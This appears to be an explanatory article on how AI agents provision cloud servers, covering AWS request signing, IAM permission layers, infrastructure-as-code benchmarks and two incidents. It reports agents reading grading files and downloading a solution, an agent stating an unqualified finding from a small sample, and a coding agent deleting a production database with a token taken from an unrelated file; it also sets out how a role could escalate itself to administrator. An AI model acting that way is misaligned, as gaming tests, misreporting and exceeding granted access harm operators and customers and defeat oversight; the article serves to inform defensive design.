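# Whether AI agents can provision their own cloud infrastructure, and what limits them

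## What it takes to provision a server in the cloud

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so it can take many actions towards a goal. One common tool is a terminal, a text window for typing commands to a computer. Cloud providers such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft and Google rent out computers in response to such commands if each one includes a valid credential, a key or token that proves which identity is making the request. An agent with a terminal and a credential can therefore, in principle, rent servers. Engineers call this provisioning, which means creating and configuring computing resources such as servers, storage and networks.

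Many organisations want agents to provision servers because the work is repetitive and takes up skilled staff's time. However, an agent that obtains its own computers might keep running unmonitored, which could contribute to loss of control, a situation in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. In both cases, how much an agent can provision depends on who opened the account, whose card pays, and what limits the provider has set.

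### What a cloud provider sells

The basic product is the virtual machine, a share of a physical computer that software isolates so that it behaves like a separate computer. *The NIST Definition of Cloud Computing* (Mell and Grance, 2011), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, classes this as infrastructure as a service. The customer controls the operating system, storage and applications, and can run any software. The provider controls the underlying hardware, which many customers share. Customers usually know at most which country or data centre a machine is in.

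The industry designed cloud servers to be rented without human contact. Mell and Grance list self-service first among the essential characteristics of a cloud, meaning that a customer can obtain server time or storage automatically, without dealing with anyone at the provider. They also list metering, typically with payment per use, so nobody has to agree a price or sign an order for each machine. Their definition dates from 2011, years before language models could operate a terminal, but it does not require the customer to be a person. AWS's *How IAM works* likewise describes the sender of a request as a person or an application.

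Self-service in this sense starts only after the customer has an account, and opening one involves some steps designed for a person.

### One command, followed through

AWS calls its virtual machines "instances" and sells them through a service named EC2. A customer can start one with the provider's command-line interface (CLI), a program that turns typed commands into requests to the provider's systems. Here is a command adapted and shortened from the example that AWS gives in its guide to the tool:

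```
aws ec2 run-instances --instance-type t2.micro --count 1
    --key-name my-login-key --image-id ami-xxxxxxxx
```

The instance type determines the hardware (t2.micro is a small one), the count is the number of machines, and the key name identifies a login key that the new machine will accept. The image is a template for the machine's disk that includes an operating system. The full example also names a section of a private network and a set of firewall rules. A user can usually omit either of these, and AWS will choose a default, according to its *run-instances* reference page.

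Pressing enter makes the CLI translate the line into a request to the provider's application programming interface (API), the set of operations that a provider accepts from outside software. AWS describes the CLI as essentially a "wrapper" around that interface. Before sending the request, the CLI signs it. The credential has two parts for this purpose: an access key ID, which travels with the request and names the identity, and a secret access key, which does not travel. AWS documents the arithmetic. The CLI writes the request in a standard form and hashes it, which gives a short fingerprint of the text. It joins the fingerprint to the time, the region and the name of the service to make a "string to sign". Then it applies a keyed hash function, HMAC-SHA256, five times:

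```
k1          = HMAC("AWS4" + secret key, date)
k2          = HMAC(k1, region)
k3          = HMAC(k2, service)
signing key = HMAC(k3, "aws4_request")
signature   = HMAC(signing key, string to sign)
```

AWS runs the same calculation and compares the results. If someone has altered a signed part of the request in transit, the signatures differ and the request fails. A signature is valid only for one region and one service, and AWS rejects a request that arrives more than 15 minutes after its time stamp. The CLI signs requests automatically, so the user sees none of this.

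A matching signature proves only that the sender had the secret key. The request also includes an internet address and a label for the software that sent it, but neither shows whether a person, a script or a language model composed the command. An agent's operator is the person or organisation that runs it and answers for its account and bills. If the agent can read its operator's key, it can sign requests exactly as the operator would. Temporary credentials, which come with a session token, reduce the exposure somewhat because they stop working after a set time.

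Once AWS has verified who is making a request, its identity and access management system (IAM) denies the request unless a policy allows it. A user can check their permissions without starting a server by adding a "dry run" option to the command. AWS then reports whether the permissions are sufficient.

Besides permission to create a server, the account needs enough quota, which is the provider's limit on how much of a resource it may use at once. AWS's *What is Service Quotas?* explains that each service sets default quotas and that customers can request increases, which the support department may approve, deny or partly approve. For ordinary instances, the quota limits the total number of virtual processors the account is running, so one large machine can use as much of it as many small ones. AWS says that quotas on new accounts let customers increase their usage gradually and make a large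 bill from a sudden spike less likely.

The provider must also have a machine free. A cloud is a finite stock of hardware, although Mell and Grance note that it often looks unlimited to the customer. AWS's *Error codes for the Amazon EC2 API* classes an exhausted quota as a client error, the kind usually caused by something the customer did, and a shortage of capacity as a server error, which lies on AWS's side. A customer can apply for a higher quota, but in a shortage has to wait, ask for fewer machines or try another type.

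If the request passes every check, AWS returns structured text that includes an identifier for the new instance and its state, "pending". After a few minutes the state changes to "running", and the customer can log in and use the machine like any other computer. The procedure is old and does not depend on AI. The sample response in AWS's guide shows a launch time in July 2013.

Charges begin at the same moment. AWS bills a running instance by the second, with a one-minute minimum, whether or not anyone uses it, according to its *Amazon EC2 instance state changes*. Stopping the instance ends the charge for it but not for its disks. Terminating it is permanent, but by default AWS deletes only the main disk and keeps charging for any others. A person or an agent can therefore easily run up a bill by forgetting about a server.

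### Four interfaces and one set of requests

The CLI is one of several ways in. Yang, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *Cloud Infrastructure Management in the Age of AI Agents*, describe four:

- A software development kit (SDK) is a library for a programming language such as Python. One call in a program can create and configure a virtual machine, and the library takes care of the several API operations behind it.
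- The CLI does the same from a terminal. It suits queries and one-off jobs.
- Infrastructure as code works from files that declare the resources the customer wants, say three machines on one network behind a firewall. A tool such as Terraform compares the declaration with what already exists, draws up a plan, and sends the requests that close the gap.
- A web console offers menus and buttons. It demands no programming, but a job may take many clicks in the right order.

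Yang and colleagues compare the underlying API to an operating system's system calls, because whatever a cloud lets its users do must eventually become API calls. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Systems Foundation for Agentic Cloud Management*, also describe the interfaces as converging on the API. AWS, for example, caps the rate of EC2 requests for each account in each region, and calls from applications, the CLI and the console all count towards that cap, according to its *Troubleshooting API request errors*. The interfaces do not overlap completely, however. Yang and colleagues found Microsoft's dashboard of regional outages and maintenance only in the web portal.

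Removing the CLI from an agent's computer does little to restrain the agent if the key is still there, because it can write a short Python program instead, or build the signed request by hand from the published instructions. A permission or quota applies to the request itself, so it holds whichever interface the agent uses. Li and colleagues report that agents increasingly work through this existing stack. They also report that Microsoft, Amazon and Google now sell their own agents for running and troubleshooting cloud systems, and that makers of infrastructure-as-code tools are adding connections for language models.

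### The chain from account to upkeep

The command above worked because many of the requirements for provisioning a server were already met. The full set runs from an account and a means of payment to the work of keeping the machine useful. The table shows who normally supplies each requirement and the error code AWS returns when one isn't met.

| Link | Who normally supplies it | Typical refusal |
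|---|---|---|
| Account | The operator | `PendingVerification`, or `Blocked` |
| Payment method | The operator | `OptInRequired`, while AWS verifies the card |
| Credential | The operator | `AuthFailure` |
| Permission | The operator | `UnauthorizedOperation` |
| Quota | The provider; the operator may ask for more | `VcpuLimitExceeded` |
| Capacity | The provider | `InsufficientInstanceCapacity` |
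| Running machine | The provider, on the agent's command | None |
| Upkeep | The operator, the agent, or both | No single code |

A provider groups a customer's resources, identities and bills under an account. To open one, AWS asks for an email address and password, contact details, acceptance of a customer agreement, a valid payment method with a billing address, and a phone number to which it sends a code. It may also present a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to tell people from software, and may require further verification from customers in India. Activation usually takes minutes but can take up to 24 hours. An agent needs someone to provide the phone and bank card that make these steps easy for a person.

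The operator goes through these steps once. After that, the account stays open, the card stays on file and the key works until it expires or someone revokes it. An agent given a key with permission to start instances therefore doesn't have to repeat the steps that required a person, and it can do the rest by writing text. Its progress may again depend on a person's decision if it reaches its quota and has to ask the provider's support staff for more.

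Operators can add financial safeguards such as budget alerts and hard spending caps. A budget alert notifies someone when recorded spending passes a set amount. With only an alert in place, the servers keep running until somebody acts on it. With a hard spending cap, the provider refuses or stops service at the limit.

Upkeep gets less attention than launching a server, but it lasts longer. Yang and colleagues divide the management of cloud infrastructure into provisioning, updates and monitoring. Updates and monitoring continue after the machine starts, and somebody has to keep paying for it. Some updates can be made on a live machine, while others require tearing it down and building a new one, which affects whatever depends on it. When a customer stops an AWS instance and starts it again, the machine usually moves to different hardware, loses any data on the temporary disks attached to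 the old host and, unless the customer has reserved an address, gets a new public one. Software that uses the old address will not find it. AWS also warns that when commands are issued in quick succession, the result of one may not be visible to the next.

### Three cases

How much of the chain an agent has to supply itself depends on who supports it. Discussions of agents and cloud computing commonly involve three cases, and evidence about one is often of little use for judging the others.

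The most common arrangement is an agent working inside its operator's account. For example, a company gives a coding agent a key and asks it to set up a test server. The account, payment card, credential and permission are already in place, so the agent only has to issue the commands. The provider knows which customer to bill, and the operator can revoke the key, shut down the machines and read the logs. These controls also cover anything the agent rents without being asked, but they help only if the operator notices.

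An agent might also open an account on a person's behalf, for example when a user without a cloud account asks it to get one and put a website on it. The agent then has to complete the sign-up form, the phone code, the CAPTCHA and any know-your-customer (KYC) check, in which a provider verifies a customer's identity before giving service. The person can provide a name, a phone and a card, and is responsible for the bill. These obstacles concern whether a provider will deal with software acting for a customer, and have little to do with whether the software can run a server.

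In the remaining case, the agent acts for nobody, so no person would accept the bill. It has to find a payment method and pass identity checks by itself, or use someone else's credential or machine. A stolen key would let it skip the account setup and work in the victim's account, within the victim's permissions and quotas, until the victim or the provider cut it off. The agent would also have to handle upkeep, including the monthly bill and any message from the provider asking what the machines are for.

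## How well agents operate cloud tools

Most tests of agents on cloud work start with an account that is already open and paid for, so they cover agents working for their operators. In an early test, published in June 2025, Yang and colleagues at the University of Michigan built four prototype agents, one for each of the interfaces described above, and had them manage virtual machines on Azure, Microsoft's cloud.

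### The Michigan study

The agents' three provisioning jobs were to create one virtual machine, create three on the same network, and connect three to a load balancer, which spreads incoming traffic across machines. Each job had eight trials with different prompts. A trial failed if it took more than 100 steps, each a single action such as generating a program or clicking a button. Other tasks covered monitoring and updates to existing machines. The table gives success rates, with the average number of steps in brackets.

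| Interface | Provisioning | Updates | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLI | 100% (1.6) | 67% (3.0) | 80% (1.0) |
| Infrastructure as code | 100% (2.0) | 33% (5.0) | 40% (2.5) |
| Programming library (SDK) | 67% (4.5) | 67% (2.0) | 80% (1.25) |
| Web console | 33% (46.0) | 67% (20.0) | 100% (2.75) |

The CLI agent usually produced the right command immediately. The infrastructure-as-code agent needed two steps, one to write a Terraform file and one to deploy it. The web agent had to read the changed page after each click, and when a task required several machines, it kept making mistakes until it reached the step limit.

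Two of the update tasks changed a running machine, one by attaching a disk and the other by turning on boot diagnostics. A harder task converted a standard machine to a "spot" machine, which is cheaper but which the provider can take back. This requires saving an image of the old machine, destroying that machine and building a new one from the image. The CLI, SDK and web agents failed at saving the image. The Terraform agent did better because it only had to edit one attribute and Terraform handled the teardown, but it still had the lowest update score overall. Terraform's record of existing resources ought to help with updates, but the full record did not fit in the model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once.

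Creating a machine is easier than changing one because the request contains nearly everything the agent needs. To change a machine, the agent also has to find out how it is configured, what depends on it, and whether the change can happen in place. The CLI and SDK agents needed extra commands for this, and each added a chance of error. Consistent with this, the web agent succeeded twice as often at updates as at provisioning, which Yang and colleagues attribute to the console displaying the existing configuration.

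Monitoring tasks included checking whether a machine was running and finding its public address. The web agent did best at these, since consoles present this information well. Terraform was a poor fit because its files describe which resources exist and contain little about how they are performing.

These results are now mainly of historical interest. Three of the agents used Azure Copilot, a version of GPT-4 tuned for Azure, and the web agent used GPT-4o. The 100% figures show that even models of that generation could rent a few servers from a terminal. The largest job involved three machines and a load balancer, so the figures provide little evidence about larger systems.

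### Code that parses, deploys and does the job

Researchers who say that a model writes working infrastructure code may mean that the code parses, that it deploys, or that the resulting infrastructure is correct, secure and economical. Scores on these measures differ a lot, as a made-up example can show. Suppose a small company asks for a cheap server for a public website, with remote login allowed only from its office. A model returns this Terraform file, shortened here:

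```
resource "aws_security_group" "web" {
  ingress {
    from_port   = 22
    to_port     = 443
    protocol    = "tcp"
    cidr_blocks = ["0.0.0.0/0"]
  }
}

resource "aws_instance" "web" {
  ami                    = "ami-xxxxxxxx"
  instance_type          = "m5.4xlarge"
  vpc_security_group_ids = [aws_security_group.web.id]
}
```

The file has no syntax errors, AWS recognises the name of every setting, and the server refers to firewall rules that the file defines. It also deploys if the image identifier is current and the account has enough quota. Once someone installs web software on the new machine, the site loads.

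However, the firewall rule opens every port from 22 to 443 to the whole internet. Port 443 carries encrypted web traffic, so visitors need it. Port 22 is for remote login, which the company wanted to restrict to its office. The server is also much too big, with 16 virtual processors compared with one for the t2.micro in the earlier example. A syntax checker would pass both settings and AWS would accept them, because some customers have good reasons to choose them. Someone would have to read the file, run a security scan or see the bill to notice the mistakes.

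Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2025) measured the gaps between these standards in *Deployability-Centric Infrastructure-as-Code Generation*. They gave six models 153 tasks, covering 58 AWS services, that required writing templates for CloudFormation, AWS's own infrastructure-as-code tool. Software checked each template's format, then its syntax, then deployed it in a real AWS test account. When a template failed, the model received an error message and could try again.

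Between 21% and 30% of templates deployed on the first attempt, depending on the model. Within 15 attempts, Claude 3.5 reached 95.5% and GPT-4o reached 55.2%. The 98% in the paper's abstract includes attempts in which a cloud engineer told the model what to fix. Syntax checks were a weak predictor of deployment, since 42.7% of the templates that passed them failed when AWS tried to create the resources. For example, a well-formed template can specify a machine image that AWS has withdrawn.

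Far fewer templates did everything the task required. For a random sample of 51 tasks, an expert listed the resources and settings that a correct answer needed. On average, 58.8% of templates included all the resources, 40.5% had all the settings, and only 25.2% had both. The researchers also ran Checkov, an open-source security scanner, on the templates that deployed. These templates passed 75.3% of the individual checks, but only 8.4% of the templates to which Checkov's rules applied passed every check.

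I would not read too much into the 8.4%.

A template with dozens of settings fails the scan if it breaks one rule, however minor. *Compared to What?* (2026) notes that failure rates mean little unless human-written templates go through the same scanner, because a bad score may come from a careless model, longer files or a scanner that flags almost everything. *Security-First Evaluation of Text-to-Terraform* (2026) cites several studies that found security flaws in infrastructure code written by people. The scan results therefore show that someone should review generated templates, but not that models write worse ones than engineers do.

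Neither the intent check nor the scan measured cost, and neither does Amazon's benchmark, SWE-InfraBench. *SWE-InfraBench* (Tarasova, Balp-Straffon and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges that code can pass its tests and still be inefficient or insecure once deployed, and suggests adding cost simulation. The DN42 bill, described later with billing controls, came from real infrastructure that worked but was wasteful.

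SWE-InfraBench has 100 tasks, each requiring a change to an existing codebase of about ten files. The code uses the AWS Cloud Development Kit, which lets engineers define infrastructure in a general-purpose language such as Python. Unit tests check the CloudFormation template the code generates, and nothing is deployed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best of 20 models, scoring 34% on a single attempt. It reached 64% when it could try again after seeing the full test output, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 65% when it also received AWS documentation. Tarasova and colleagues warn that the test output often contains the exact value needed to pass, so these gains may be larger than an engineer would see in practice. The paper appeared in June 2026, but its newest models date from spring 2025.

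In *Verifier-First Evaluation of Agentic LLMs for Infrastructure-as-Code Generation*, Jouini (2026) tested GPT-4o and the newer GPT-5.4 on 186 Terraform tasks. To pass, the code must be valid, Terraform must be able to produce a plan from it, and the plan must satisfy a written policy that encodes the request's purpose. GPT-4o passed all three checks on 41.4% of tasks at the first attempt, and GPT-5.4 on 62.4%. Most of the improvement came from validity, which rose from 59.1% to 84.9%. GPT-5.4 failed the policy check on more tasks than GPT-4o did (28 against 18), partly because more of its answers reached that check.

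Jouini's tasks come from IaC-Eval, a 2024 benchmark on which GPT-4 scored about 19%. Older scores on it need some caution, because *IaC Generation with LLMs* (2025) reports that only 59% of the benchmark's own reference answers passed Terraform's planning stage. Jouini updated the tasks and rechecked every reference answer, so his 62.4% is not directly comparable with the earlier 19%.

### Infrastructure that other people are also changing

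In a company, an agent is rarely the only one changing the infrastructure. Suppose a Terraform file declares three servers, and during an outage an engineer adds two more from the command line. The file no longer matches the running infrastructure, a problem called drift. Terraform won't detect the two new servers, because it tracks only the resources it manages. If the engineer had altered one of the original three, the next Terraform run could undo that change.

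Yang, Guan and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Cloud Infrastructure-as-Code Reconciliation with AI Agents*, built NSync, a system that updates Terraform code when it no longer matches the infrastructure. NSync reads the provider's log of API requests, works out what the engineer meant to change, and edits the code to match. This is difficult because the log includes resources that someone created and then deleted, and may list events out of order. The researchers tested NSync on 372 cases of drift in five real Terraform projects, the largest with over a thousand resources. They created the drift by making changes whose correct Terraform code they already knew, so they could check NSync's edits.

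An off-the-shelf Claude agent succeeded in 49% of single attempts, compared with 80% for NSync. Given three attempts, the Claude agent succeeded at least once in 71% of cases and NSync in 97%. NSync has tools for finding the relevant parts of a large codebase and keeps notes from earlier successes, which suggests that the scaffold, the software around the model, matters a good deal. However, none of the edits ran against live infrastructure during the repair. Engineers can usually run a faulty program to see what breaks, but testing a faulty change on a production network this way may take the company offline.

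Agents can also interfere with each other. Li and colleagues describe a case in which one agent tries to delete a virtual machine while another tries to destroy and rebuild it. If the rebuilding agent goes first, the deleting agent may find the machine gone, retry, and delete the replacement, even though each agent acted sensibly given what it could see.

The prototype CloudWeaver sits between agents and the provider and holds back requests that conflict. In a small trial with six Azure operations, running everything possible in parallel took 18.3 seconds, but Azure rejected one of two simultaneous changes to the same network. Running the operations one at a time took 33.0 seconds, and CloudWeaver completed all six in 25.6 seconds. The trial measured the coordination software, not the agents' success rate. A capable agent could probably recover from Azure's rejection by waiting and trying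 again. The deleted replacement is a harder problem, because neither agent can learn from Azure's error message what the other is trying to do.

### Current models on running systems

Two studies from August and September 2026 tested much more recent models on live systems. *InfraBench* (Gao, Yang et al., 2026) tested 18 combinations of model and scaffold on 12 tasks, such as recovering a hung database server or setting up a storage cluster. The agents worked on machines from CloudLab, a research testbed, and had full administrator rights and typically 30 minutes.

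Anthropic's Fable 5, running in the company's Claude Code scaffold, did best, with an average score of 89.2% and 28 of 36 attempts completed perfectly. The older Sonnet 4.6 averaged 52.6% in the same scaffold. Across all 18 combinations, the agents passed 91.5% of checks on whether the service worked, 80.9% of checks on durability, such as whether a repair survived a restart, and only 38.9% of checks on cleanup. The cleanup figure comes from only two tasks, and in one of them agents left the incident marked as open in almost every attempt.

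Gao and colleagues attribute many of the failures to agents stopping at the first visible sign of success. Sometimes agents did damage while investigating. In 13 of the 18 combinations, at least one attempt opened a damaged database before copying its log, which can discard the information needed to recover it. A few agents searched for the grading files, and one downloaded the published solution, so some scores on that database task are suspect. Poor cleanup would cost money on a commercial cloud such as AWS, which keeps charging for disks until they are deleted. CloudLab has no such charges, and the tasks involved no cloud permissions or quotas.

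*Coding Agents Aren't Enough!* (Goldberg, Engelberg et al., 2026) tested agents in a real company's live AWS environment, which spanned several accounts. Claude Code (with Claude Opus 4.8) and OpenAI's Codex (with GPT-6 Astra) were given the AWS CLI and read-only credentials, and asked 28 security questions, such as which storage buckets were public. The researchers then pooled the findings of all the systems, weighted them by importance, and scored each system on its share of the total. Claude Code found 34% and Codex 28%, against 55% for a product made by Sola Security, where the researchers work. The company stood to benefit from that result and a model did the grading, so the ranking is weaker evidence than the mistakes the paper documents.

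In one case, Claude Code reported that no bucket policies existed after sampling only 40 of roughly 5,000 buckets. In fact, 65 buckets in the account had a policy that let anyone read them. The agent's limited number of turns explains why it took a sample, but not why it stated its conclusion without qualification and gave the sample size only in the accompanying metadata. An agent that makes the same mistake when managing servers could report that it has shut everything down while some machines are still running.

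### Missing skill and missing access

Some of these failures come from a lack of skill. Models invent settings that don't exist, declare a repair finished before it is, or generalise from a small sample. Jouini's results suggest that newer models invent fewer settings, but the other two problems still appear in the most recent tests.

Other failures come from missing information rather than a lack of skill. When Jouini gave GPT-4o tools for looking up documentation, its score rose from 41.4% to 70.4%. Allowing up to three retries as well raised it to 84.4%, and adding the text of the policy to the prompt raised it to 93.0%. The number of policy failures fell from 14 to 3, so in most of those cases the model could write the right code once it knew the requirement. Showing the model the policy is similar to showing it the marking scheme, so 93.0% is not a fair estimate of unaided performance,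 but a company can give its agents its own policies in the same way.

The most common error in Zhang and colleagues' study, at 14.7% of the total, was also partly of this kind. The models, which were only writing templates, left blanks for values such as a login key's name or a network's identifier, as if these already existed and the user would fill them in. An agent with a terminal could often list the account's keys and networks and choose from them, but it would still have to ask a person which email address should receive alerts.

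Missing access is a different problem, because an agent cannot get a permission, a quota or a bank card by writing better commands. The benchmarks contain few failures caused by missing access, mainly because the researchers arranged it beforehand. Zhang and colleagues supplied an AWS account, Gao and colleagues supplied administrator rights, and *DeployBench* (2026), which tests whether agents can install research software, starts each task on a Google Cloud machine that is already running. Goldberg and colleagues instead withheld write access, so neither of their agents could have rented a server, however capable it was.

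Lack of skill is probably no longer the main obstacle to an agent setting up a small, standard server in an account with the right permissions. GPT-4-class agents did this from the command line in 2025, and later models have improved on related tasks. There is much weaker evidence that agents can manage large systems that have to stay correct while other people change them.

The evidence is also weaker for long tasks. Zhang and colleagues deleted every resource after each test, and InfraBench usually stopped after half an hour. *Infrathon* (2026), a benchmark on speeding up the software that trains and runs AI models, allows 12 to 24 hours per task. GPT-6 Astra led after a quarter of that time and Claude led after half, so results from a short test may not hold for a long job. None of these benchmarks covers the work of keeping a server useful for weeks, which includes installing security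 updates, renewing certificates and answering the provider's emails.

*Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure* (2026) examined changes that agents submitted to real software projects, and found that those modifying both an application and its infrastructure were harder to integrate than success in a sandbox would suggest. None of the agents in these tests had to open or fund a cloud account. Replication tests, covered later, come closer to those conditions because they measure whether an agent can set up a copy of itself on another machine.

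## How permissions limit an agent inside an account

An agent working in its operator's account can do only what its credential allows. Goldberg and colleagues, for example, used read-only credentials. How much protection this gives depends on the policies behind the credential, and several policies can apply to a single request.

### How AWS decides a request

A policy is a document that allows or denies particular actions on particular resources. AWS refuses all requests by default except those from the root user, the identity that comes with a new account and has full access to it.

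AWS (2025) describes the order of the checks in documentation for its European Sovereign Cloud. The software first gathers every policy that applies to a request and looks for a statement denying the request. If it finds one, it refuses the request, even if another policy allows it. Otherwise, it works through the layers below and refuses the request at the first one that doesn't allow it. A "role" in the table is an identity that a person or program takes on for a limited time.

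| Layer | What it sets | Who typically writes it |
|---|---|---|
| Resource control policy | The most anyone may do to an account's resources | Central administrators |
| Service control policy (SCP) | The most any identity in an account may do | Central administrators |
| Identity policy | What one user or role may do | The account's administrator |
| Permissions boundary | The most one user or role may do | A security team |
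| Session policy | The most a role may do in one session | Whoever writes the software that requests the session |

Of these layers, only the identity policy grants anything. AWS's *Service control policies (SCPs)* explains that a user without an identity policy has no access, even if the SCP allows every action. It works the other way round too. An administrator can give a role every permission AWS has, and the role still can't do something that the SCP leaves out. What an agent can actually do is the overlap:

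```
effective permissions = identity policy ∩ boundary ∩ session policy
                        ∩ SCPs ∩ resource control policies
                        − anything explicitly denied
```

The symbol ∩ means "allowed by both". If nobody has set up a boundary, for example, that term drops out.

Some resources, such as storage buckets, can have their own policies, which can grant access directly to a named user. That user can then get in even if their identity policy and boundary don't list the action. An explicit denial still holds, and so does the SCP. An operator who wants to be sure that an agent can never do something should therefore explicitly deny it rather than just leave it off the list of permitted actions.

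SCPs exist only within an "organization", AWS's term for a group of accounts under common control. They restrict every user and role in the member accounts, including root users, but they don't restrict anyone in the management account, which the company uses to run the group. An agent with a key to the management account is therefore not restricted by SCPs, and a developer with a single standalone account doesn't have them.

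### Two requests from the same agent

Suppose a company gives a coding agent a role for running test servers. The company's central administrators don't want anyone in the test account to rent the expensive machines that people use for training AI models. In simplified form, the two policies might look like this:

```
Identity policy on the agent's role
  Allow   ec2:RunInstances, ec2:DescribeInstances,
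          ec2:TerminateInstances
  On      all resources

Service control policy on the test account
  Deny    ec2:RunInstances
  On      instances
  If      ec2:InstanceType matches "p4d.*" or "p5.*"
```

The p4d and p5 families are machines with powerful graphics processors (GPUs). The account also keeps AWS's default SCP, which allows everything, because removing it without a replacement would make every request from the account fail.

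The agent first asks for one t2.micro, the small machine from the earlier example. AWS checks the signature, gathers the policies and looks for a denial. The company's SCP contains one, but its condition doesn't match a t2.micro. The default SCP and the role's identity policy both allow the request. Nobody has set a permissions boundary or a session policy, so AWS grants permission and then checks the quota.

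Next the agent decides that its tests would run faster on a GPU and requests a p5.48xlarge. This time the denial matches, and AWS returns `UnauthorizedOperation`. The denial overrides the role's permission to launch servers, and AWS would refuse the request through any other interface too.

A request to create a database would also fail, in this case because nothing in the role's policy allows it. The account's administrator could allow it by adding a line to the policy, so an agent could get the database by persuading that administrator. But the administrator could not approve the p5 machine, because only someone with authority over the whole organization can change the SCP.

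The example also doesn't block the oversized m5.4xlarge from the previous section, because that type is not on the list. The agent could rent one or even fifty of them. A stricter SCP would deny every type except a few small ones. Even then, the policy would apply to each request separately, regardless of how many machines were already running or their total cost.

### Keys, roles and the right to grant permissions

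An agent can get its permissions through a long-lived access key or a role. A key works until somebody revokes it, and it may sit in a file on a laptop for years. With a role, the agent or the software around it asks AWS for temporary credentials. In an example from an AWS security post on agents, these credentials last an hour. The request also attaches a read-only session policy, so the agent can only read with those credentials, even if the role allows more.

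Expiry helps most against credentials that people forget about. It does little during the hour the credentials are valid, since an agent can make thousands of requests in seconds. If the agent has a terminal on a machine that holds the broader role, it may be able to use that role directly and never request the narrower session, so the narrowing should happen in software that the agent can't change or bypass.

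Some permissions also let their holder obtain others. For example, an agent whose role only lets it create roles, attach policies to them and switch to them could make itself an administrator. It could create a new role, name itself as a permitted user, attach AWS's ready-made administrator policy and switch to that role. A boundary on the original role would not automatically apply to the new one, but the SCP would, because it covers every role in the account.

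A server in AWS can have its own role, which lets software on the machine call other services. An agent that can launch servers and assign roles to them could gain more permissions by starting a small machine with a powerful role and logging in. For this reason, AWS requires a separate permission (`iam:PassRole`) to assign a role. An operator who allows an agent to launch servers should check which roles it can pass to them.

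Microsoft makes some of these choices for its customers. In Entra, its identity management system, no one can assign an agent identity the role of Global Administrator, Privileged Role Administrator or User Administrator. Microsoft also blocks the permission to manage other identities' roles, and an administrator can't override the block. Customers can still give agents many other roles, including Billing Administrator and Network Administrator. These rules cover Microsoft's directory of users and applications. Access to Azure servers depends on a separate set of roles, which the customer assigns, so the customer still has to avoid giving an agent a role that lets it assign more roles.

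### What cloud providers now offer for agents

When an agent uses a developer's credential, a provider can't tell the two apart, so the large providers now offer agents and tool servers separate identities that label an agent's requests.

In Google Cloud, an agent can hold its own permissions, so Google tells administrators to grant access to the agent's identifier. Google Cloud's *What's new in IAM* announced the general release of policies that grant or deny particular agents access. Google Cloud also ties an agent's credentials to a certificate by default, which should make a copied credential much less useful on another machine.

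Microsoft's equivalent, Entra Agent ID, became generally available on 1 May 2026, according to Microsoft's *Agent Identities, Blueprints, and Users*. Microsoft says an administrator can block all agent identities at once or allow only specific ones. Each identity is created from a template called a blueprint, and agents inherit the permissions granted to their blueprint. This saves work, but one careless grant reaches every agent created from that blueprint. Monitoring is less developed. Microsoft acknowledges that its audit logs do not distinguish agents from other identities by default.

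AWS has put more emphasis on tool servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to outside tools. The agent sends a request to the server, which forwards it to AWS. The general-purpose AWS server can call over 15,000 API operations, according to a March 2026 AWS post. It gives the agent no extra authority because it uses the user's own credentials, as AWS notes in its troubleshooting guide.

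The server does add a label, `aws:ViaAWSMCPService`, that policies can test for. A company can let a developer delete storage buckets but block the same deletion when it arrives through the tool server. AWS attaches the label itself, so the agent can't remove or forge it. Google Cloud has a comparable control for its own tool servers, and its *Control MCP use with Identity and Access Management* gives a sample policy that blocks every tool not marked as read-only.

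An agent with a terminal can avoid these labels by skipping the tool server and running the ordinary command, which makes its request look exactly like the developer's. AWS acknowledges this and recommends removing general-purpose tools from agents that don't need them. Similarly, Google Cloud's *Prevent read-write MCP tool use* states that Google's control does not cover servers run by others. If a company used an SCP to ban all requests through AWS's tool servers, agents with a terminal could still send unlabeled requests from it.

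The labels add little for an agent that provisions servers from a terminal. The permissions on its role matter more because they apply on both routes.

### How an agent deleted PocketOS's database

In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the main database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The company's founder, Jer Crane, published an account the next day titled *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

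The agent was doing a routine job in staging, a copy of the system for testing, when it found that a credential didn't match. It decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. It found the token it needed in a file unrelated to the job. Crane had created the token for adding and removing web domains, and did not know that it also worked for everything else in the account.

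One request deleted the volume that held the live database, along with its customer-visible backups. Railway asked for no confirmation, and Crane says the deletion took nine seconds. PocketOS restored a three-month-old copy, which left its customers without booking records for people arriving to collect cars.

The agent was working under written instructions. When Crane asked for an explanation, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and cited an instruction never to guess and another against destructive git commands. (Git is a tool for tracking changes to code.) A model's later explanation is weak evidence of why it acted. A request to Railway is not a git command, so the agent did not quite break the wording of the git rule, but it ignored the rule's obvious purpose. Crane concluded that system prompts are "advisory, not enforcing", and I think he is right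 about this.

Crane's claim that every Railway token is effectively all-powerful is more open to dispute. In Railway's reply, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab wrote that narrower tokens existed, limited to one workspace or one project, and that the token in this case had the widest scope available. Abdelwahab conceded that the steps for creating a token didn't make it obvious which scope to pick. According to Railway's *Public API* guide, a user gets the widest token by choosing "No workspace" from a menu, a label that doesn't suggest full authority.

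Even the narrower tokens might not have been enough. They restrict where the holder can act, but Crane also complained about what it can do there. A token for managing the live site's domains needs access to the live site. If it allows every operation there, the holder can also delete the database. An AWS policy can allow one without the other, for example by permitting only changes to domain records.

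Railway later recovered the data, which Crane did not know when he wrote his post. Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026), dated 1 May, announced that deletions through its API would be reversible for 48 hours, as they already were in its web dashboard. This limit is useful because it protects the customer even when the credential permits the deletion.

### How an agent destroyed DataTalks.Club's servers

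Two months earlier, an agent had wiped the servers behind DataTalks.Club, which runs online data engineering courses. In this case the operator was watching. In *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, Alexey Grigorev (writing as alexeyondata) describes the evening in detail and takes the blame.

Grigorev was using Claude Code to move a different website to AWS. The agent advised him to keep the new site separate from the course platform, but he put both in one Terraform setup to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. He had also just changed computers, and Terraform's state file, which records what already exists, was still on the old one. Without that record, Terraform began building everything again.

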